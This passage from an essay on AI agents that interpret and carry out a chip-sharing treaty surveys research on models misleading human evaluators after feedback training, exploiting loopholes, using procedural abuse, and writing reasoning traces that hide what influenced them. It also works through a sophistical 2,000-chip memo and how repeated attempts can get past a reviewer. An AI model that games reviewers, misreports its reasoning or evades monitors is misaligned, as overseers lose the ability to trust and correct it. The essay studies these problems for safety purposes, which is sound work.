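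The researchers then paid people to judge the models' outputs from before and after feedback training. They hired 35 evaluators for the passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who had three minutes per question and earned twice as much for a correct verdict as for a wrong one. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. None of the evaluators knew which version of a model had produced an output.

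| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, ratings of arguments on this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest official tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the models hardly improved at the tasks. In the first row, evaluators of the trained model did worse than chance.

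The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's outputs. Those judging arguments used the full three minutes with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, sometimes by starting out in favour of one answer and finishing in favour of the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their fabricated evidence was more believable. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on quick tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed all of them.

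When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests the flawed reward was the cause.

This kind of sophistry does not require an intention to deceive, which may make it harder to detect. A technique that examines a model's internal activity had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

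The percentages can't be applied directly to a foreign ministry. The models were small even for 2024. The programming run used a substitute for human ratings, although it agreed with the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators agreed with each other. Most people also need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the evaluators had to take much on trust. But an official with a long treaty file and many decisions to approve in a morning is in a similar position.

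The experiment also provides no direct evidence about current models or about lawyers. Developers now train models much more on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and the run with the correct reward suggests this should help. It will probably help least with treaties, because no program can check whether reserve chips count, so someone's approval is likely to remain part of the reward.

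### Reading a rule whichever way pays

A model can also reach an answer that serves its goal by exploiting an ambiguity. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave models a goal and then a request that conflicted with it. In the simplest version, the model has a stock of objects, such as gold rings, and is told to keep as many as it can but to comply with requests. A user then asks for "some".

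Llama 3.1 70B handed over a single object in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash exploited the loophole too. They did so whether they held 10 objects or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive. They had not misunderstood the request, because when asked separately what the user wanted, both models always answered more than one object.

A harder version used rules of the form "A and B or C", written without a comma. Suppose a client pays 30% tax if she lives in Texas and is married or has donated to charity, and 10% otherwise. She is single, lives in New York and has donated. If the first two conditions belong together, the donation alone puts her at 30%. If the last two belong together, the 30% rate applies only to Texas residents, so she pays 10%. The researchers also tested each rule with the percentages swapped. A model that always groups the words the same way would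 give her the lower rate in only one of the two versions, so only a model that changes its reading to suit her would give her the lower rate in both.

The larger models exploited the ambiguity more successfully than the smaller ones, though none managed it every time. Of the three commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited it most and GPT-4o least. When the facts left only one possible answer, the larger models accepted it more than 90% of the time, even when it put them at a disadvantage.

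In one transcript, from a card game with the same kind of rule, Claude worked out its score and wrote "Therefore, I earn 10 points." It then noted that the question asked for the maximum, looked for another valid interpretation, found one and claimed 90. This reads as a clear example of motivated reasoning, although a model's written reasoning isn't always what produced its answer.

In the tax version, when the researchers asked which rate the government would prefer, several models chose the lower one, sometimes explaining that high taxes can reduce revenue in the long run. Llama 3.1 70B picked the higher rate only 7% of the time. This makes the tax results harder to interpret, because a model that judges that the government wants less tax has no conflict to resolve. It is also a little worrying, because a treaty agent could use similar reasoning to conclude that the recipients would prefer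 a smaller transfer, perhaps on the grounds that a contributor that keeps more chips will have more to share later.

These models were instructed to keep the rings or minimise the tax, but an agent whose ministry wants low transfers is in the same situation. The more serious limits are that the models date from 2024 and early 2025, each test was a single exchange in English, and no model was penalised for exploiting a loophole. Models that had learned from DeepSeek's R1 to reason at length mostly didn't exploit the loopholes, so longer reasoning doesn't automatically lead to more exploitation.

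In the study of legal zero-days, models could not reliably find hidden flaws in whole legal frameworks. That result does not necessarily conflict with this one, because the ambiguity here was in a single sentence. The word "net" in the chip treaty is much closer to the single-sentence case.

### Winning by procedure

An agent can win without misreading the law if the rules let it wear the other side down. *LegalSim* (Badhe, 2025) simulates lawsuits between two software agents that choose among 13 moves, such as requesting documents, asking for sanctions or offering to settle. A rule engine blocks moves that the procedure forbids, and a simulated judge rules partly at random. Valid moves can still be abusive in combination. In one illustration, a bankruptcy filing freezes the case for sixty turns, and then a series of document requests runs up the other side's costs.

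Badhe compared the win rates of four agents, counting a settlement as half a win. An agent trained by trial and error won 74% of the time. GPT-4o won 57% when a small learning program chose its general tactic and 43% when it chose its own moves. A set of hand-written rules won 25%. Badhe also scored the agents on procedural pressure, mainly the costs and delay they imposed on their opponents. The two agents that won least often applied the most pressure, with the hand-written rules scoring highest and GPT-4o alone second.

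The ranking isn't very solid. In a league where every agent played every other, the trial-and-error agent had an advantage only over the hand-written rules, which it had practised against. Its training also directly rewarded it for burdening its opponent, so it unsurprisingly learned to do that. The simulation also only approximates legal doctrine.

Still, the tactic is easy to imagine under a treaty. The contributor's agent might ask for consultations on the meaning of "net", then for a technical review of the chip count, then for a postponement until the review is finished. The treaty may allow each step, and the chips would arrive two quarters late. The Vienna Convention requires states to interpret and perform treaties in good faith, but it would be hard to show bad faith in any one request.

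### The argument for 2,000 chips

The official could read in the memo that the state owns 100,000 chips and that 60,000 of them will each be out of service for one day this quarter.

1. "Net" means what is left after a deduction.
2. Engineers leave equipment that is under maintenance out of their figures for available capacity.
3. This quarter's maintenance schedule lists 60,000 chips.
4. Net capacity is therefore 40,000 chips, and 5% of that is 2,000.

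The first three statements are true, which is what makes the memo persuasive. The fourth treats a chip that is missing for a day as if it were missing for the whole quarter. If 60,000 chips each lose one day in ninety, the average loss is about 667 chips. So even if the treaty allowed a deduction for maintenance, the state would owe

(100,000 − 667) × 5% ≈ 4,967.

The honest part of the argument saves the state 33 chips, and the trick saves it almost 3,000 more.

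An interpreter can reject the memo without doing that calculation, using only Article 31 and the principle of effectiveness. On the agent's reading, a state that gave every chip one day of maintenance each quarter would owe nothing. A treaty meant to spread access to computing power can't sensibly be read that way when another reading is available.

The same principle counts against leaving out reserves, but in that case an annex or several years of unchallenged practice might outweigh it. Nothing in the treaty's context supports the maintenance reading.

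The principle doesn't help against an invented fact. If 60,000 chips really had burned out, a payment of 2,000 might be about right. An agent that merely assumes this can write a memo with no legal mistakes, and somebody would have to inspect the chips to find the problem.

Several agents could also produce the same result without any of them writing a bad memo. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that when a team of agents does something illegal together, each may find its own part lawful and attribute the illegality to another agent. One agent could list the chips due for maintenance, another could take 5% of the chips not on the list, and a third could ship them, without any of the three having to check whether the list should affect the payment.

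### Ten tries at one reviewer

A reviewer who knows the principle of effectiveness will send the memo back, but the agent can write another. Suppose the reviewer is good and wrongly accepts only one bad argument in ten. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65, or 65%.

To keep that chance below 10%, the reviewer could approve only about one bad argument in a hundred. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, programmers accepted 47.9% of the trained model's wrong programs. A reviewer with that error rate would approve at least one of two bad memos 73% of the time.

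Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who has rejected nine memos about the same clause will probably read the tenth with suspicion. However, the agent can draft ten arguments privately, estimate which one the reviewer will like best and submit only that one. If its estimates were perfect, that memo would have a 65% chance of acceptance, while the reviewer would still believe the risk was 10%. Training on human feedback works a bit like this on a huge scale, since the model produces many answers and training reinforces the ones that people approve.

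Rerunning an agent until it gives a low figure leaves several runs in the logs, but an agent that searches through different readings within one run may leave no such record. Searching is legitimate in itself, and a conscientious lawyer will also consider ten readings. But she reports the ones that go against her client and takes all of them into account when estimating *p*, the probability that reserve chips count. An agent that discards the unfavourable readings will report a *p* that is too low, so the limit on acceptable risk will no longer protect against excessive risk.

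### "The treaty doesn't bind me"

An agent could argue that the treaty doesn't apply to it at all, as in a hypothetical in *Treaty-Following AI*. The agent would argue that it can't be a party to the treaty because it has no standing in international law, and that it doesn't inherit a state party's duties because it isn't an organ or agent of that state. It would add that its developers trained it to follow the treaty's text, not any national law that puts the treaty into effect. It would conclude that it has no duty to comply. Private companies are in a similar position under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which creates duties for states and applies to companies only through national legislation.

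This is awkward because the premises are reasonable. States have not given AI systems a place in international law, and lawyers disagree about whether an agent's acts count as acts of its state.

If an agent concludes that it has no legal duties under a treaty, the best reply is that the treaty still limits its conduct, because that limit is built into the agent. Developers have already trained models on written principles inspired by the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and by Apple's terms of service, though no model is a party to either. The agent is supposed to ask whether the planned conduct is lawful for its state, and its own legal status doesn't affect the answer.

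In the chip case the denial is also useless to the government, because the state owes the chips whoever ships them. If 2,000 arrive when 5,000 are due, the state hasn't met its obligation. The argument is more dangerous when a treaty forbids something, such as attacks on another country's networks. If the agent's acts aren't the state's acts, the state might claim it has attacked nobody, although it could still be at fault for failing to prevent the harm.

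Maas and Olasunkanmi think a sophisticated agent loyal to its government would have a reason to argue like this, and an official could also prompt it to. They don't claim that any agent has done so. The simplest remedy is a clause stating that the treaty covers the parties' AI agents.

### The best reading or a defensible one?

The 2,000-chip memo and the denial are both bad arguments. It is harder to say what the agent should do with a respectable argument that is probably wrong. Suppose the agent's honest estimate of *p* is 60%. A neutral judge would say the state owes 5,000 chips, but a government lawyer could defend 4,000 in public without embarrassment.

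There are good reasons to make the agent follow the best reading. Doing so avoids the mismatched payments that arise when each agent favours its own side. It also makes testing much easier, because an agent that looks for the best reading should give the same answer whichever state it works for, so testers can swap the parties and see whether the answer changes. If agents may choose any defensible reading, the answer is expected to change, and testers can no longer tell permitted partisanship from bias. Such agents also have to practise finding arguments for conclusions they already prefer, which is the habit that produces sophistry.

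The case for defensible readings begins with Maas and Olasunkanmi's point that states will want agents that take some account of their interests. A state whose agent conceded every close question would lose steadily to one whose agent didn't. There may also sometimes be no best reading. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent may conclude that the law is truly indeterminate. A supposedly neutral choice might then just reflect the leanings of whoever trained the model. O'Keefe and colleagues add that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. International law similarly changes partly because states press claims that others reject at first.

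Even a permissive standard has to exclude excuses, so O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to tell whether an agent is making a good-faith effort to follow a reasonable interpretation or "merely offering a defense or rationalization". They argue that an agent predicting what a court would decide should ignore improper influences, as American federal courts must when they predict how a state's highest court would rule on a point of state law. Likewise, the chip agent shouldn't rely on the fact that inspectors never look at maintenance schedules.

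A government wouldn't need its agent to argue for a favorable interpretation if it could dictate that interpretation itself. The US president can issue interpretations of law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a law-following agent could refuse to apply one, and whether requiring it to refuse would intrude on the president's authority. If the agent must accept its government's official view, the legal adviser can sign an opinion that maintenance chips don't count. If it may refuse, a machine can overrule the official whom the constitution put in charge. For a treaty, the first option seems worse, because one party's opinion doesn't bind the others, who agreed to rely on the agent so that they wouldn't have to rely on that government's word.

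One compromise would be to separate arguing from acting. The agent ships 5,000 chips, in line with the best reading of the treaty, and writes the strongest honest case for 4,000, which the government's lawyers can take to the other parties. If they win, the state gets a credit of 1,000 chips next quarter. This works for payments, which a state can recover, but not for an attack on a power grid or the disclosure of a secret.

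### What a reviewer would need to know

*Treaty-Following AI* leaves open what skills international lawyers would need to recognise legal sophistry. The evidence is indirect but gives some hints.

Reviewers have to read the sources an agent cites. Deeks and Hollis caught ChatGPT's irrelevant source on African state practice only because they asked for the document and read it.

Reviewers should also test the reading on extreme cases. Asking what would happen if every chip got a day of maintenance quickly exposes the flaw in the 2,000-chip memo. Programmers similarly test a program on a few inputs, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows how this can fail. In a pilot study, their evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the model learned during training to pass tests of that kind. A reviewer who always asks the same questions may eventually receive memos that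 answer those questions well but are wrong about something else.

Legal skill may not be enough to spot a bad argument. The flaw in the maintenance argument is obvious to an engineer who knows that a chip is down for one day, but much less obvious to a treaty lawyer who sees 60,000 entries on an official schedule. The choice of lawyer also matters. Specialists in different branches of international law tend to favour different rules, so a trade lawyer might miss a flaw that a human rights lawyer would catch, and vice versa.

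The Jessup moot court experiment offers mild encouragement, since good presentation did not completely hide the AI memorials' weak analysis from the judges.

None of this shows how often a treaty lawyer would accept a bad argument from a current model. To measure that, researchers would need arguments that are certainly bad. The maintenance memo would qualify, but the argument for leaving out reserves would not, because competent lawyers could disagree about it and a reviewer who accepted it might be right. Such a test could measure how well reviewers catch clear tricks, but close cases, where a partisan agent has the most room to argue for its government's preferred answer, would remain hard to score.

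## Do the agent's stated reasons show how it decided?

A reviewer can confirm that the argument in an agent's memo is sound, but that doesn't show that the argument produced the figure. If the agent chose the figure because it was ordered to keep transfers low, it could write an equally careful memo next quarter, even if the facts have changed and the figure is wrong. To predict what an agent will do, the other parties need to know what drives its decisions, and they would naturally look first at its stated reasons.

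### A method described but not applied

Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT about customary international law and found a gap between its description of its legal method and the evidence it could give to support that description. Anyone who claims that a rule is custom has to show that states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it (*opinio juris*).

ChatGPT's conclusions were good. It answered that custom forbids torture but not the death penalty, and it rejected a customary territorial sea of 15 nautical miles. Deeks and Hollis then suggested that states which still execute people might be "persistent objectors", states that escape a customary rule by consistently opposing it. ChatGPT declined to use the label, because a few states resisting a rule is different from widespread disagreement about whether it exists. Meta AI, asked many of the same questions, performed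 about as well but sometimes needed more prompting.

When asked for evidence, ChatGPT and Meta AI sometimes gave weak or made-up support for their claims. ChatGPT had claimed that Australia objected to Peru's territorial sea of 200 nautical miles, but the documents it offered showed only that Australia supports a 12-mile limit for itself. When pressed, it conceded that Australia had not objected. It also cited two cases in which China's highest court overturned convictions as evidence that Chinese courts enforce the ban on torture, but the court may have acted mainly because somebody else had confessed to the crimes. Meta AI cited a nonexistent International Court of Justice judgment on the death penalty.

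Finally, Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT what method it used. It replied that it looks for state practice and *opinio juris*, which is the textbook answer. When they asked for a more technical explanation in a separate chat, it said it predicts likely words from patterns in its training, without independently evaluating any evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT simulates a lawyer's analysis without doing the review the analysis requires.

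They are probably right, but the second answer is no better than the first as evidence of how ChatGPT decided. A model trained on articles about language models can reproduce an explanation of how they work, just as it can reproduce the test for custom. The missing documents are stronger evidence, because if ChatGPT had reached its conclusion about Australia by examining Australian practice, it should have been able to produce the objection.

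Maas and Olasunkanmi cite this case study as a warning about reasoning traces, which goes slightly beyond its evidence. Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT for explanations after it had answered and did not examine any traces. A trace written before the answer might show more accurately how the model decided. Testing this requires an experiment in which the researchers already know what influenced the answer.

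### Planting a cue

The usual way to do this is to create the influence. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges it. The score is

faithfulness rate = switches with an acknowledged cue / all switches to the cued answer.

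*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces this approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that suggested answers and other planted features changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that models in the 2023 experiments also often gave a stereotyped answer and justified it on other grounds. Those models predate the ones trained to reason at length.

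*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to two reasoning models. When one of six cues changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When further training led models to exploit such cues for reward, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions that ranged up to graduate-level science. The cue always pointed to a wrong answer. The five cues that added text changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate. Two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) acknowledged the cue in 56.3% and 81.0% of cases.

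The results depended heavily on the type of cue and the method of counting. For Young's main figures, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning admitted relying on the cue. A second method searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and sent unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
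| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key hidden in the question's data | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The row for an expert's opinion is the most relevant to a treaty agent because it most resembles an official stating a preferred answer. The two methods disagree there by more than 40 points, probably because a model's reasoning can mention the professor's opinion without identifying it as the reason for the answer. A treaty agent's trace might similarly mention that the ministry prefers a low figure, then present that figure as a reading of the clause. A word search would pass that trace because it mentions the preference. Young did not have people check a sample by hand, so it is hard to say which method is more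 accurate.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in a 2025 study and 74.8% in Young's later one. But Young's cues were more explicit, his judge may have been more lenient, and the model may have changed between the studies. The difference is therefore poor evidence that traces are becoming more faithful.

A trace that reveals the ministry's influence is much stronger evidence than one that doesn't. Suppose the ministry's wish for a low figure drives 200 of an agent's 1,000 decisions, and the traces reveal this 54% of the time, which is roughly how often Claude acknowledged an expert's opinion. Inspectors who read every trace would catch 108 of these decisions and miss 92. The other 800 traces are clean because the wish had no effect. Of the 892 clean traces, 92 would therefore still hide the ministry's influence, so a clean trace would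 lower the probability that the wish drove a decision from 20% to about 10%. With Qwen3.5-27B, which acknowledged the expert only 24% of the time, the probability would fall only to 16%.

### The trace and the memo

These figures apply only if inspectors can read the trace. Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for the telltale words. On average, about 87.5% of the traces mentioned the cue, compared with 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its traces and in none of its answers.

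Young describes this as the models suppressing what they know, which goes further than the data. Final answers are short, and a model may have learned to leave out how it reached them. The effect on an overseer is the same either way. If a government keeps its agents' traces secret and sends the other parties only the memos, those parties receive the text least likely to reveal how the agents decided. Traces may contain military or diplomatic secrets, so governments will have a legitimate reason to withhold them.

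### What the cue test can miss

The test can err in both directions. Young asked each question only once without a cue, so some answers might have changed anyway. If a cue had no effect, a trace that doesn't mention it is honest, but the test counts it as unfaithful. This matters most for the cue about an earlier answer, which changed only 650 answers and had the lowest acknowledgement rate.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues more broadly, based on experiments with fairly small models, that a trace can be faithful without naming the cue and that looking for particular words can mislead. Any explanation leaves something out. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites earlier work in which models' explanations named only some of the causes of a decision, as people's explanations do. A legal opinion isn't dishonest just because it doesn't mention that the lawyer was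 tired when she wrote it. But the other parties to the chip treaty care about one cause in particular, the government's own preference, and a trace that omits it is useless to them even if everything else in it is true.

The test may also make traces look more reliable than they are. Young describes experiments on 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. An agent might similarly leave its government's preference out of its trace when that preference happens to match the law. Inspectors would then see no sign of the preference until it diverged from the law.

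Unfaithful reasoning also occurs on naturally worded questions with no planted cues, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found. Some models had systematic biases that their reasoning never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical steps to get past difficult parts of a problem. Models trained to reason at length were unfaithful less often than others, but still sometimes were.

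Asking an agent for reasons can change its decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites studies in which a request for an explanation changed how accurately a model answered. This is partly intended for a treaty-following agent, because its legal analysis is supposed to influence what it does. But an agent that has to write an analysis may behave differently from one that doesn't, so a test of one is weak evidence about the other.

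### Does the cited authority do any work?

Legal decisions allow a more direct test, because the stated reason is usually a rule or case that researchers can replace. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) ran this test on seven open-weight models, using four sets of legal questions covering court decisions and contracts. The researchers kept the facts the same, replaced the rule or case that supposedly governed them with an unrelated one, and used the model's internal activity to track its verdict as it formed.

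When asked for the governing authority, the models named the right one 66.7% to 100% of the time, but their verdicts depended on it much less. On CaseHOLD, a test about the holdings of American cases, individual models changed their verdicts in 0% to 21.7% of cases after the swap. Verdicts changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of cases on questions from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, and in 43.3% to 50.0% on contracts. Larger models and one adapted for legal reasoning showed the same gap.

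In the chip case, the researchers could replace the 5% clause with one about the opening hours of the pool's office. If the agent still concludes that the state owes 5,000 chips, the 5% clause it cited seems to have played no part in its decision. Deeks and Hollis saw something similar in their conversations, where the conclusion remained even though the evidence for it was missing.

However, an unchanged verdict may have an innocent explanation. A competent lawyer handed an irrelevant clause might ignore it and apply the right one from memory. She might also have several good reasons for the same conclusion. Suppose the text of the chip treaty, an annex and three years of practice all show that reserves count. Removing any one of them leaves the answer at 5,000, although all three are genuine reasons. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* points out that when several factors are each enough to produce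 a decision, a test of whether any single one was necessary will give a score of zero.

Testers could avoid this problem by removing all three reasons at once. If the agent still gives 5,000, something other than its stated reasons is supporting the figure. The models in the experiment were also fairly small (8 to 70 billion parameters), so the rates may differ for the models a government would buy.

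### Traces that nobody can read

Even an accurate reasoning trace is no help if people can't understand it. *Treaty-Following AI* explains how traces can become unreadable without any intention to hide anything. When training rewards only the right answer, nothing keeps the intermediate steps readable, and they may drift towards whatever works for the model. R1-Zero, an early version of DeepSeek's reasoning model, mixed English and Chinese in its traces. A bilingual reader could follow that, but a trace might also use ordinary words with unusual meanings, which would be harder to understand.

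Some designs do without the reasoning text altogether. A normal reasoning model has to put its intermediate results into words before it can use them in later steps. A "continuous thought" model keeps them as vectors, the long lists of numbers it computes with, and feeds them straight into the next round of calculation. An overseer would see only the order to keep transfers low and the figure of 4,000. The model could still write a memo, but only as an explanation after the fact, like the one ChatGPT gave Deeks and Hollis.

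Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect or predict a model's behaviour from what is visible, usually the trace. It is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because a trace can omit a lot and still give a useful warning. Penalising misconduct that shows in a trace can reduce monitorability, because the model may learn to hide the misconduct. In September 2026 OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

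### Do hard problems force honest reasoning?

There is a good argument that traces are more reliable than all this suggests. Some problems are too long for a model to solve in one step, so it has to write down intermediate results and build on them. If one of those results is false, the final answer comes out wrong. A model that solves such a problem correctly must therefore have used the reasoning it wrote.

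The argument works well for arithmetic. Suppose the agent has to count a state's chips across 40 sites, subtract those that have burned out and credit last quarter's overpayment. It needs the running totals, and a made-up total would make the result wrong.

Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that this "faithfulness by necessity" extends to law, because a false premise often makes a legal conclusion easier to reach. An agent that wants to reach 4,000 has to address the preamble about spreading access to computing power. It could work out why the treaty's purpose doesn't outweigh its wording, which is hard, or falsely claim that preambles carry no weight in interpretation, which takes one sentence. The false claim wouldn't stop the agent from completing the rest of the analysis. Maas and Olasunkanmi worry that agents could fool themselves this way, as well as their readers.

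This seems right for disputed readings. But treaty work also involves a lot of counting and following cross-references, and there the argument from necessity is still somewhat persuasive. An inspector could reasonably trust the part of a trace that adds up the chips more than the part that explains why reserves don't belong in the total.

If a model needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem, its trace will contain the steps it needed, but not necessarily everything that influenced it. A model can follow a hint without working anything out. For example, an order to keep transfers low can determine which conclusion the agent aims for, even if every calculation leading to that conclusion is genuine.

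Researchers have tested whether models need their reasoning traces by cutting a trace short or inserting a mistake, then checking whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which models could still reach the correct answer after such tampering. A model could also do this by noticing an inserted mistake and correcting it, so the result doesn't prove that the trace had no effect on the answer. The trace's influence varied between tasks, and several studies found that larger models' reasoning was often less faithful. One plausible reason is that a stronger model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. If so, as agents improve, fewer treaty questions will be hard enough that an agent has to write out the reasoning it actually uses.

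The length of a trace doesn't reliably show whether it is faithful either. In the 2025 study of Claude and DeepSeek, unfaithful traces tended to be longer than faithful ones, but Young found no consistent relationship. The model with the longest traces ranked tenth out of twelve for faithfulness, and the one with the second-shortest ranked second.

### The accepted method or acceptable results?

If the parties can't be sure how an agent reasons, they might judge it by its conclusions instead. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a pragmatic view on which the parties test agents under pressure until they agree that the conclusions are right, or at least acceptable to everyone, and free of improper influence. They would not have to confirm that the agents follow the Vienna Convention's method.

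The case for judging an agent by what it does, rather than by how it reasons, is strongest for a single transfer. A state that owes 5,000 chips and delivers 5,000 has met its obligation, however its agent arrived at the figure. If a dispute arises, the state's lawyers can argue the law as usual, and a tribunal will rule on what the state did. The delivery would be no better if the agent had been required to reach the figure the way a lawyer does.

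Lawyers have reasons to want more. Many legal theories hold that a decision-maker with power over others owes them reasons, and that a reason invented afterwards doesn't discharge that duty. The parties also agreed to a method, not just a text, and may not trust an agent that ignores it. Maas and Olasunkanmi accept that even on the pragmatic view, honest reasoning would help explain an obvious breach. For example, if an agent shipped too few chips because it misread the annex, an inspector who knew this could correct the misreading without having to guess the cause.

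In practice, the parties also can't test every case. Whether a chip counts might depend on twenty yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is switched on, whether an annex mentions it and whether anyone has objected to leaving it out. These facts can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or about a million, so a thousand tests would cover about 0.1% of them. If the parties know that an agent applies Article 31, they have some reason to expect sensible answers in the other 99.9%. But an agent that has learned always to choose the higher figure might pass all thousand tests, if the higher figure happened to be right in each, and then go wrong when a new annex favours the lower one.

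A pragmatist can reply that most of the twenty facts will rarely matter, and that good testers would change the important ones first. This helps, but the testers need to know which facts are important to this particular agent, and if it doesn't reason like a lawyer, a lawyer's guess may be wrong. So even parties who care only about results need to understand the agent's method well enough to predict when its answer will change, though they don't need an exact record of how it thinks. Maas and Olasunkanmi leave the choice to states, some of which may insist on the human method while others accept reliable results.

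### Nobody can read a judge's mind

Treaty parties already accept a similar risk with human judges. A judge may decide by instinct and find the arguments later, and no reader of the judgment could tell. Maas and Olasunkanmi point out that people generally take a judge's stated reasoning as a fair account of how the judge thought, even when they disagree with it. People assess judges by their conduct across many cases, such as whether similar disputes end in similar ways and whether bribes or personal interests affect the outcome. Deeks and Hollis add that critics have long accused judges and scholars of doing much what ChatGPT did, declaring rules of customary international law without looking at what states do.

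One reply is that people have a reason to trust a judge that doesn't apply to a machine. A judge and the diplomats who drafted a treaty have similar brains and human experiences, so they probably mean roughly the same thing by "reserve". An agent's concept might match theirs in every ordinary case but also include any chip that runs at less than half its capacity, and nobody would notice the difference until a state slowed its chips to that level.

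*Treaty-Following AI* reviews research on whether language models and people share concepts. In one experiment, a small language model trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child hears in ten years, accurately predicted people's brain responses to language. Language models also form representations of physical objects that resemble human ones. Like people, they are swayed by how a question is framed and are bad at making up random coin flips.

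Other findings suggest that models and people think differently. Models match people on some versions of an analogy puzzle but not on others, and some add numbers in a way that no person would. Maas and Olasunkanmi conclude that the evidence doesn't establish that machines and people share legal concepts. Little of that evidence concerns law. A chair is a much easier concept than good faith, which even human lawyers from different traditions understand somewhat differently. The negligence study, in which models weighed precautions much as jurors do, comes closer to showing shared legal concepts, but it compared verdicts and not the concepts behind them.

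Some researchers think that a machine must share human concepts before anyone can align it with human values or laws. Others consider this a prejudice in favour of human ways of thinking, and would accept any system that always reaches valid conclusions. An accountant wouldn't mind a calculator that used a strange method if its sums were right, but would mind if the method worked for short numbers and failed for long ones. Similarly, non-human concepts are worrying mostly because the system might fail in cases that nobody has tested, and a broad treaty on AI leaves more of these than one clause about counting chips.

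### Prediction or judgment?

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, reject the idea that the treaty loop involves any legal reasoning. They survey how regulators and others define AI agents, and criticise many of them for describing software as if it had a human mind. They fault Maas and Olasunkanmi for writing that an agent can "reflect" on a treaty and "reach a decision". They argue that a language model predicts the next piece of text rather than weighing legal risk as a judge does, so the loop's designers can only hope that the predicted text will be a refusal. They call this "advanced prompt engineering" and say that the real constraints on an agent are the permissions that determine which systems it can reach and the sandbox, a closed environment that limits what its actions can affect.

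The point about prediction describes how a model produces text but not how often the text is right, so those who want only reliable results can accept it and keep testing. Some neuroscientists also think the human brain works largely by predicting what it will sense next, so prediction alone may not rule out judgment. Maas and Olasunkanmi claim only that their agents follow treaties in a thin, functional sense. They present the loop as one simple design and mention training a model towards compliance as another, so the charge of prompt engineering applies mainly to an agent that relies on instructions alone. The charge is fair for that kind of agent, since the legal text and an order to obey it made only a modest difference in the LARA tests.

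Osmond and Jego's argument about permissions is stronger. A program that controls the shipping system can block a transfer whatever the agent's trace contains, true or false. In the chip case it could refuse any transfer below 4,000, because neither reading of the clause allows one. Between 4,000 and 5,000, the decision depends on whether reserves count, so someone would have to interpret the treaty before writing the rule. If the government's own programmers did so, the other parties would again be relying on that government's reading.

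## Which training, checking and testing methods could help?

A program that controls shipping can block a transfer of 3,999 chips, but it can't decide whether reserve chips count under the treaty. If the agent decides this, its developers need ways to improve its interpretation, and other people need ways to test whether it has improved.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, set out a research agenda for legal alignment, which they define as using law in the design of AI systems, as distinct from regulating the companies that build them. Developers can train systems to comply with the content of legal rules, borrow lawyers' methods of interpretation when a rule is unclear, and copy legal institutions that deal with problems of trust, such as an employee's duty to ask when an instruction is ambiguous. Kolt and colleagues see compliance with law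 as a minimum for safe AI, not a complete solution. They also complain that most existing tests measure how well a system performs legal tasks, and few measure whether it obeys the law while doing something else.

### Training on written rules

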